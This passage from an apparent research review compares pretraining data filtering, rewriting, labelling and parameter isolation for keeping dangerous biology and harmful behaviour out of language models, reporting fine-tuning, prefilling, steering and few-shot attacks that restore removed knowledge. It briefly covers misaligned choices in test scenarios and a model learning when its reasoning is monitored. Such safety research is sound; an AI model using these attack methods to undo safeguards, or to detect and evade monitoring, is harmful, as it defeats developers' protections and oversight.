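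| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

On the cloze version, both filters brought the model down to about the level of guessing. The multiple-choice result is weaker, because the weakly filtered model still scored 9 points above chance on the robust questions, half the unfiltered model's margin of 18. Some of those 9 points may reflect test-taking skill, since discarding 405 questions probably did not remove every clue to the answers.

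O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated ability. The results for the weak filter fit that well, but the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, though the average fell by only about half a point. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain at predicting the last words of passages. Removing virology seems unlikely to cause that gain, so differences of a few points between single training runs probably deserve little weight.

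The filtered models might have scored badly on dangerous biology because the filter had also removed practice with exam questions. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, leaving out the flagged biology. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

### Fine-tuning attacks

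For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a model's activations when the text turns to a chosen subject. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering, with lower scores on the multiple-choice version and higher scores on the cloze version.

The filtered and circuit-broken models performed differently once the researchers started changing the weights. The main attack fine-tuned each model on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. This favoured the attacker, because the benchmark's questions came from the same papers. After a small amount of this training, the circuit-broken model scored as high as the unfiltered model. The filtered models also improved, but still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model at the end of the attack. According to Casper and colleagues,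 the best defences based on fine-tuning and unlearning have consistently failed within dozens of steps. The longest attack in the earlier studies of this kind that O'Brien's group found ran for 3,000 steps.

An attacker without those papers might instead gather the sort of text that the filter had removed. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on 150 million tokens from the 80,000 mid-training documents that their classifier had rated most likely to be on target. This raised scores less than the same amount of text from the WMDP papers did, especially on the cloze version. The researchers expect the difference to shrink for an attacker who has everything the filter removed.

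Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which involved no dangerous material, did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology, but it quickly made circuit breaking stop working. This difference probably matters a great deal in practice, since far more people fine-tune open models for harmless purposes than for building weapons.

One attack did work against the filtered models on the multiple-choice version. It shifted the model's activations directly, without changing the weights, and raised scores surprisingly far. The same attack failed on the cloze version, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it brought out test-taking tricks more than knowledge of biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts that contained sample questions and answers.

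O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a large number in absolute terms. Someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to continue for thousands more at little extra cost. The team expects good data to be harder to get than the additional training.

### How far the durability result carries

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about durability, ranking stringent filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. Its experiments removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences instead of text and range from 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models.

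However, the 300 million token figure doesn't apply in every setting. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about one billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens. They then measured how many tokens of biomedical papers a filtered model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed about 100,000, thousands of times fewer than O'Brien's group used without closing the gap between their filtered and unfiltered models.

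The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which probably takes much less text than learning the facts needed to answer expert questions. The models also differed in size and in the amount of training text. Still, a claim that filtering resists a certain amount of fine-tuning means little unless it includes the subject and the test.

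Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make filtering harder to undo. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that pushed the weights in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. The advantage grew with model size; the smallest model needed three times as many tokens as with filtering alone. This result supports Casper and colleagues' suggestion that tamper-resistance methods might work better during pretraining. The method also uses the removed text in training, but to make the model predict it badly, which is quite different from the use Li and colleagues proposed.

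### Dangerous information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance when they had only the question, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

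Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. But no defence tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplies the information that the filter removed.

How serious this is depends on how much a model helps someone who already has the information. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) argued that it would probably help little, because anyone who could find the text to give the model could also read it. O'Brien, the paper's first author, no longer finds this convincing and says in a post on the forum LessWrong (2026) that the argument relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He says he already knows how to code, yet gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments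 around the clock. By the same reasoning, a model could greatly help someone who has the relevant papers but lacks the skill or time to apply them.

A filtered model can still use the missing material if someone supplies it. For a closed model, this weakness can be an advantage. A developer could train one filtered model and give only approved biologists access to a database of the material, though this arrangement doesn't help once the weights are public.

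### Training on false biology

Teaching a model false information about dangerous subjects might make it harder to misuse than only leaving out the true information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced the content with garbled school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the mid-training data of strongly filtered models.

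Training on false documents as well as filtering made the models no more resistant to attack than filtering alone, apart from seeming to slow their relearning slightly on the multiple-choice version of the test. These models also often scored higher on dangerous biology before any attack. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that contradicted one another, so the models never formed a consistent false picture. A more carefully planned set of documents might do better, since an earlier, smaller experiment at Anthropic succeeded in implanting false beliefs.

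### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared six ways of detecting it, from matching a list of suspicious names to having Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against written rules.

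They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of the model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, with a maximum of 1.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the entire corpus.

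Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on the small classifier made the filter worse. Models trained on the data it filtered did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained with no filter. The researchers think this may be because real web documents differ too much from their generated ones. A developer therefore can't rely on a filter's score on artificial examples, and has to train models to find out whether the filter works.

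The small classifier alone did best. At the chosen threshold, it reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

Anthropic's filter left about two thirds of the measured knowledge in place. By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* left half on the robust questions, although the models and questions differ too much for a close comparison. Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, science, code or prose. Mathematics results fell at some filter thresholds and rose at others.

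This independently supports the claim that a filter can remove some dangerous knowledge with little downside. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to see whether the knowledge came back, and left that question for future work. The unfiltered model also scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove.

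### Larger and more capable models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size. On the original WMDP-Bio questions, the unfiltered model scored 53%, while Llama 3.1 8B, which has only slightly more parameters, scored 72%. The tests also measure only factual knowledge, not the ability to plan an experiment or work out why one failed, which may matter more to someone trying to make a weapon.

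A more capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed. A reader of O'Brien's LessWrong summary of the paper objected that a model with a good grasp of physics and chemistry could work out how to build a bomb if someone described the desired effect without using the word "bomb". Preventing that would mean removing the general science too, or weakening the model's reasoning. This was hardly a concern at 6.9 billion parameters, and the experiments did not test for it.

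The Chinese developer Moonshot has since tried filtering on a far larger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places in the three-trillion-parameter class. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot says it has reduced the model's capacity for cyberattacks, but hacking may be especially hard to filter because it uses the same skills as ordinary programming, which no developer would want to remove.

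O'Brien considers Moonshot's results on its private benchmarks weak and worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. He thinks *Deep Ignorance* may have painted "a too rosy picture" by emphasizing what filtering can do more than how an attacker could get around it. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working as models improve. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that stop a model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt. He expects that finding such methods will be a hard scientific problem.

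## The case for keeping the information in another form

Instead of training on raw harmful text or leaving it out, developers can label it, have a language model rewrite it, or train on it in a way that confines what the model learns to a few parameters, which they then delete. Researchers who favour these methods accept that a model with no experience of harmful text handles it badly, and that a model trained on it in raw form tends to reproduce it. If outsiders may get the weights, the most important difference between the methods is how much harmful material they leave in the model.

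### Labelling harmful text

Later work builds on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers split documents into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments. In front of each sentence they put one of two special tokens, a "good" label if the sentence was acceptable and a "bad" label if it was too toxic. The model trained on labels and sentences together, which means maximising

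log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

where π is the probability the model assigns, x₁ is the first sentence and c₁ is its label. The model thus learns what kind of text follows each label. To get clean text, the developer starts the output with the good label.

These models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion training tokens. The classifier gave their unprompted output an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with labels. Filtering out the worst documents also worked well. But in separate tests on leaks of personal information and badly formatted code, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method.

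Labels worked best when the model had them from the start of training. On personal information, a model with labels throughout training scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model with labels only in the second half (lower is better). Korbak and colleagues concluded that learning the desired behaviour from the start is better than learning the undesired behaviour and then unlearning it.

In another test, a separate language model wrote prompts meant to provoke offensive replies, with each round building on the prompts that had worked best so far. After ten rounds, the labelled model was still much less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity was rising with no clear sign of levelling off.

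Labelling training text as toxic or clean teaches a model to write either kind, depending on the label. An attacker who can only send prompts does not control the label, but someone with the weights does, and can use it to make the model write toxic text.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with several kinds of rewriting. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, taking the higher of the scores from a small classifier and a language model, and treated each passage according to its score.

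Llama 3.1 8B rewrote passages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining why the subject was sensitive. The new versions took formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. One original was a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a note that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynchings were and how they were connected to racism. The rewritten text totaled more than 100 billion tokens.

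The researchers turned passages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and another politely declines and explains why. They also had a model turn these conversations into articles about the ethics of the behaviour in question, and they call these articles moral education data.

Finally, they inserted a marker token at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe ones. The model therefore came to expect the marker near harmful text. A procedure called Safe Beam Search uses this expectation when the model generates text. It keeps several candidate continuations at once, and for each candidate y it calculates

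p(marker | y)

which is the probability that the marker would come next. It throws out the half of the candidates with the highest values, then keeps the most probable of the rest, as an ordinary beam search would.

The group trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The rate for base models was 44% after ordinary pretraining and 11% after the full treatment. Instruction tuning with safety examples then brought every model's rate close to zero, but the differences reappeared when the group fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems.

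| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with markers in harmful text | about 8% |

When the researchers introduced the marker only during instruction tuning, the rate after the mathematics training was about 30%. As with Korbak's labels, the association was much more durable when the model learned it in pretraining.

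Maini and colleagues use the second row to argue against relying on filtering. They think the model trained only on safe text complied more often because it had never seen unsafe patterns, so it had not learned how to respond to them. This is a fair objection to filtering as a way of making models refuse. It is a weaker objection to filtering out dangerous knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues set out to prevent useful answers to dangerous requests, and the test measures whether a model complies, not whether its answer would be useful.

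The method would also be weaker after a release than it looks in the table. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the marker as much less effective without the special search, which, like steering, is not part of the weights.

The weights would still contain a lot of harmful material. Rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so the trained model could learn any dangerous detail the rewriting model kept. The marked passages also keep their original wording. When Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the public version of Maini's model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, its attack success rate rose above 75%, and was over 60% even with the special search switched on. Rewriting seems to protect a model fairly well when users weaken its safety training by accident, but poorly when they do it deliberately.

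### When to introduce the rewritten text

Sam and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, asked when in pretraining a developer should start using these methods. They started each model on safe text only and added the rewritten passages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, or not at all. They trained one set of models with the marker and one without it.

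The experiments tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K. The best starting point depended on whether the models used ordinary text generation or Safe Beam Search.

| Model tested | Safest start, ordinary generation | Safest start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 20% | 0% |

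The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary generation, which matches Maini's finding for fine-tuned models. But the best results in the middle column came from models trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, so filtering was useful early on.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before safety examples can have a lasting effect. The search may benefit from an early start because the model has more time to associate the marker with harmful text. They haven't tested either explanation. The models that started earlier also saw more rewritten text in total, although safety did not rise steadily with the amount.

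The column for ordinary generation is more relevant to a developer who plans to publish the weights, since users may not run the search. Those results favour starting after about 20% of pretraining. None of these tests involved fine-tuning on harmful data, so they don't show which schedule would best withstand a deliberate attack.

Training on the rewritten text did no obvious damage to general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the model trained on it from the start and 36.1% for the model never trained on it. The gap was widest on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the models scored 12.7% and 6.0%. The researchers credit the quality of the synthetic text. Rewriting may also have preserved facts that filtering removed. Its designers wanted this, but it would be a drawback if the facts were dangerous.

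### Adding examples of good behaviour

Rewritten passages both describe something harmful and show a good response to it. Tice and colleagues tested how much the good response matters, using text about AI systems. Their documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. These documents often describe a system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The researchers generated about 2,800 for each test scenario, including news stories, research papers and science fiction.

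The researchers compared adding good examples with filtering. They used a list of terms to flag text about AI or hostile non-human minds, and replaced the flagged text, 9.3% of the pretraining data, with other text. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, so filtering helped, but much less than adding good examples. On scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates of misaligned action were 40% with the ordinary corpus, 22% with the filtered one and 6% with the one that included good examples. Combining the two methods worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

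Tice and colleagues think the filtered model did worse because its training data contained very few examples of AI systems in high-stakes situations, so it learned little about how one should behave. The effect may be smaller outside their test, because a single language model wrote all the scenarios and choosing the better of two described actions is easier than behaving well over a long task.

The advantage lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. The advantage also remained after harmless fine-tuning. However, training on good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in many other situations. It also lowered average performance on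 seven general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

A developer can add the examples late. Without the special instruction, a model that received them only in the last 1% of base-model training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model that received them throughout. This is convenient for developers, but it probably also means someone with the weights could shift the model's behaviour back with a similar amount of training.

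Such a person would also have everything in the ordinary corpus, because this method removes nothing from it. Tice and colleagues still see a role for filtering where the information itself is the problem. Their example is detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

### Unsafe behaviour from safe text

Li, Tang and colleagues at Tsinghua University argue that filtering and rewriting both target the wrong thing, because a model can work out unsafe answers from safe text. To test this, they built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of drugs and their effects, and controlled every sentence the model saw. In this world, a text that starts from a drug and says it leads to heart failure is a legitimate warning about side effects. Text counts as harmful only if it starts from heart failure and names a drug that causes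 it, because a reader could learn from it how to hurt someone.

The researchers trained models of 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text, then taught them to refuse harmful requests. All the models refused when asked directly. They then tried a prefilling attack, which supplies the first words of the model's answer, and separately fine-tuned the models on harmless data.

| Treatment of the text | Success of prefilling attack | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
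|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful sentences removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model learned to reverse harmless sentences even though it was never trained on harmful ones. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both success rates close to zero. It also cut accuracy on safe questions from about 73% to 54%, because the model no longer had enough information to answer them.

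The MedSafetyWorld result clearly demonstrates the objection that a capable model could infer what a filter removed. It is unclear how far this applies to real weapons, because the missing answer in MedSafetyWorld is one step away from a sentence in the training data, whereas a laboratory procedure involves many details that general science texts may not contain.

Rewriting did worse than filtering here, the reverse of Maini's result, probably because the harm in MedSafetyWorld lies in the facts themselves. A warning that someone could use a certain drug to cause heart failure still names the drug. With the lynching postcard, the rewriting model could change the tone and keep the facts, because knowing that lynchings happened isn't harmful.

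The Tsinghua group's own method, safety reflection pretraining, adds safety verdicts to the corpus. A small classifier reads each document in segments of up to about 100 words and labels each segment "safe" or "unsafe", with the type of harm if there is one. The end-of-text token follows every unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. Post-training uses the same format. The finished model therefore checks its own output every few sentences without any special search.

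In models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of real web text, this made attacks much less successful. Models that learned to write verdicts in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for models that learned it only in post-training. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 7% of the time, compared with more than 75% for both an ordinary model and Maini's.

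Those figures assume that the developer runs the fine-tuning service, where it mixes about 30 of its own safety examples into the customer's data and starts each of the model's answers with the token that opens a verdict. Li, Tang and colleagues repeated the test without these two precautions to simulate an attacker who has the weights. Attack success rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. They say that their method fails in this setting.

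### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Changing the text affects how a model uses harmful information, but the information stays spread through the weights. With isolation, the developer trains on the harmful text, steers what the model learns from it into chosen parameters, and deletes those parameters before releasing the model.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, set out the basic technique. In ordinary training, the algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss. Gradient routing multiplies the signal at chosen points by a number that depends on the training example. If G(v) is the modified gradient at a point v in the network, then

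G(v) = Σ α(v, u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over every point u that v feeds into. Setting all the α values to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting one to 0 stops the example from changing anything through that connection. The text still passes forwards through the whole network, so the model can use its general knowledge to read a harmful document while storing what is new in the chosen place.

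To remove a subject, the researchers add neurons to some layers, route the subject's text to those neurons during training, and then delete the neurons. A short round of training on harmless text repairs the damage from the deletion. They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the subject to remove was any story that mentioned forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed the subject better than filtering did. With perfect labels, filtering was best at keeping the subject out when they retrained the models on 64 of the removed stories.

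Routing tolerates missing labels because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the added neurons specialise in a subject, they also help the model predict unlabelled text on that subject. This reduces the prediction error, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. With filtering, by contrast, the model learns normally from any harmful document the filter misses.

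A test on virology with a 700-million-parameter model gave weaker support. The group routed just 20 tokens, such as those for "virus" and "genome", to a small part of the first eight layers. Deleting that part raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the whole model. After the model was repaired and retrained on two virology documents, its loss on virology was still 0.18 higher than before, while its loss on web text was only 0.03 higher. That suggests the removal was selective, but retraining on two documents is a very small attack.

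### Masking gradients

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the technique and tested it against a stronger attack. They trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only these parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole network as usual on the rest. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

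They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

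By this measure, someone who downloaded the masked model would find about as little biology in it as in a filtered one. Masking kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the stricter filter did. Its main drawback was that the model needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same loss on general text. The masked model's apparent resistance may come partly from being slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, its recovery in the later stages matched that of the model with only biology filtered out.

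They also measured how much knowledge escapes into the rest of the network when labels are missing. For this they trained a model of 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

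With masking, less than 1% of the information leaked. With filtering, leakage is always 100%, because the model learns everything from the documents the filter misses. Masking's leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that continues, its advantage over filtering would grow, but these models are thousands of times smaller than the largest open ones. The researchers also expect masking to have the same weakness as filtering when someone supplies dangerous information in the prompt.

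### Modules for separate subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended isolation to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. The output of a layer is

h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, which is always on, and each other E_i is a module that the developer switches on (m_i = 1) or off (m_i = 0). With four modules there are 16 possible combinations. A company could give virologists a model with only the virology module on and give the public one with every module off.

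The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. When a training batch was about virology, the core and the virology module both processed it. The module always learned from it, and the core learned from it half the time. The separation is deliberately incomplete because blocking the core from learning the subject at all would make the model worse at it when the module is on.

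Roland and colleagues measured how much knowledge of a subject remained in GRAM, a modular model, by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted the subject equally well. They expressed that point as a fraction of the full training run, giving a compute ratio of 1 if nothing is missing and 0 if the model is completely ignorant of the subject. With its modules off, GRAM came close to separately filtered models on every subject, and training it took a fifth of the compute needed for the five filtered models it replaced. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed text restored little more knowledge in GRAM than in the filtered models, but it reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method.

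With labels on only half the training data, GRAM's ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, clearly better than filtering's 0.85. But a ratio of 0.60 still means the model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Much of that ability is probably general skill with language, which helps in predicting any text. Consistent with this, the ratio for removed subjects fell with both methods as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

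The group used only half a million tokens in its attack, compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used, and expects larger attacks to recover more. It also measured only how well models predict text, and did not test whether the separation survives instruction tuning, which is a serious gap.

Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for moving hazardous knowledge in these models into experts that a developer can remove. Training on hazardous text updates only those experts and the router. During training on general text, the method blocks the router from selecting those experts, so the others learn to process it without them and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they already had. The attention layers and other shared parts stay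 frozen, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would presumably remain after the developer removed the experts.

Isolation protects released weights only if the developer deletes the reserved parameters first. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's contribution from zero to one restores the model's knowledge of the subject to the level of an ordinary model, and they suggest removing dual-use modules before publishing weights. The developer would still have the complete version, which Shilov and colleagues regard as a benefit because trusted researchers could use it for medicine or biosecurity. But an intruder who stole that version would have the dangerous knowledge without needing any data or further training. Filtering the corpus avoids this risk because the developer never creates such a version.

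## Offensive language and dangerous knowledge compared

Most of the evidence for training on harmful text concerns offensive language, while most of the evidence for filtering it out concerns biology and medicine. Li and colleagues found that training on forum posts made a model easier to steer away from insults, but they didn't test virology papers. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out virology text but didn't measure whether their models became less abusive. Both groups could therefore be right about the kind of text they studied.

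### Propensities and knowledge

In the discussion section of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish propensities from knowledge. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being toxic, trying to comply with harmful requests, or following a particular set of principles. A model can do all of these without any precise information. Knowledge, such as facts from science or engineering, is precise, and a model learns it from only a small part of its training documents. They suspect that a model sometimes needs to see harmful text to resist a bad propensity, as Li's and Maini's groups had argued. They suspect the opposite for knowledge, and think that filtering it out of the training data can build a robust safeguard.

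They call this speculation. They proposed it to explain why their results seemed to conflict with those of the other two groups, so the same results can't be an independent test of it.

There is still a decent argument for distinguishing offensive language from dangerous knowledge. To insult someone, a model needs only ordinary words and a hostile tone, both of which appear in novels, court reports and arguments about football. No filter could remove them all, and an attacker who wants abuse only has to shift the model towards one way of talking. A laboratory procedure, by contrast, consists of many separate facts, and knowing one rarely reveals the next, so an attacker has to find them all and supply them to a model trained without them.

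*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators trained on collections with no unsafe images still produced some. In case the filter had missed something, the researchers rebuilt the collection under stricter definitions of "safe" and trained again, but the models still produced unsafe images. When they used real images instead of synthetic ones, 23.1% of the output was unsafe. Further training on only safe images then raised the rate for every model. An image generator can presumably combine harmless parts into an unsafe picture, much as a language model can combine ordinary words into an insult.

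The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a slightly different distinction, saying that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Virology fits both descriptions, since it is a broad subject that takes up a small part of the web. The likely effect of filtering is less clear for a narrow piece of knowledge, such as a single procedure that appears in a handful of papers. If the filter misses one of those papers, much of the relevant text stays in the training data.

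### Re-tests on Maini's models

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* tests the claim about propensities. O'Brien and colleagues took two of Maini's models, each with 1.7 billion parameters and trained to follow instructions. One had learned from ordinary data and the other from data without toxic and harmful text. The team fine-tuned them for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and tried several attacks that don't change the weights. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to 250 new requests.

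Variants of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average, and not consistently. They were much more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, in which an attacker puts examples of harmful questions and answers before the real request. Circuit breaking protected these models. Training them to give plausible but wrong answers to harmful requests was largely ineffective.

O'Brien and colleagues count this as evidence for their hypothesis, though they caution against assuming it holds for large models. The filter made little difference even against a fine-tuning attack about an eighth as long as the longest one they used on their biology models, which supports the idea that filtering does little to stop a model from complying.

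But this evidence supports only half of the hypothesis. Neither model had trained on extra harmful text, so the comparison can't show that such text would have helped. The grading also blurs the distinction, because GPT-4o judged both whether the model refused and how correct and specific each answer was, and a model needs some knowledge to give correct, specific answers.

### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons

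Rathi and Radford provide the most detailed evidence on whether filtering out knowledge makes a model harder to control. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to learn much about weapons, so Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but excluded public health and psychology.

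One study compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Medical language is scattered across the web, and only about 23% of the documents contained none. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical phrases in the pages it keeps.

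Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, and chose 600 features that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens to cover phrases such as "insert the catheter". Running this on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier on a sample of the labels. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" means a disease or a computer program.

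They tried two versions of token filtering. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the original token never appears in the context.

To measure the effect, they asked how much computation filtering wastes on the filtered subject. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of compute C_f reaches a certain loss on medical articles, and an unfiltered model needs only C_b to reach the same loss. The slowdown is then

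C_f / C_b

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, because these models were trained on data in proportion to their size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million parameters would, and the document-filtered model did about as well as one of 330 million.

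Other tests gave similar results. After training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in the humanities or in science outside biology. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. It also made correct free-form answers to common health questions at least ten times rarer, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal mistook the illness for cold temperature, describing it as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

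The size of the effect depends on how accurate the filter is and how early filtering starts. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was roughly ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A more aggressive threshold can make up for a poor classifier in a large enough model, but it also lowers performance on everything else.

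### Missing knowledge and slow relearning

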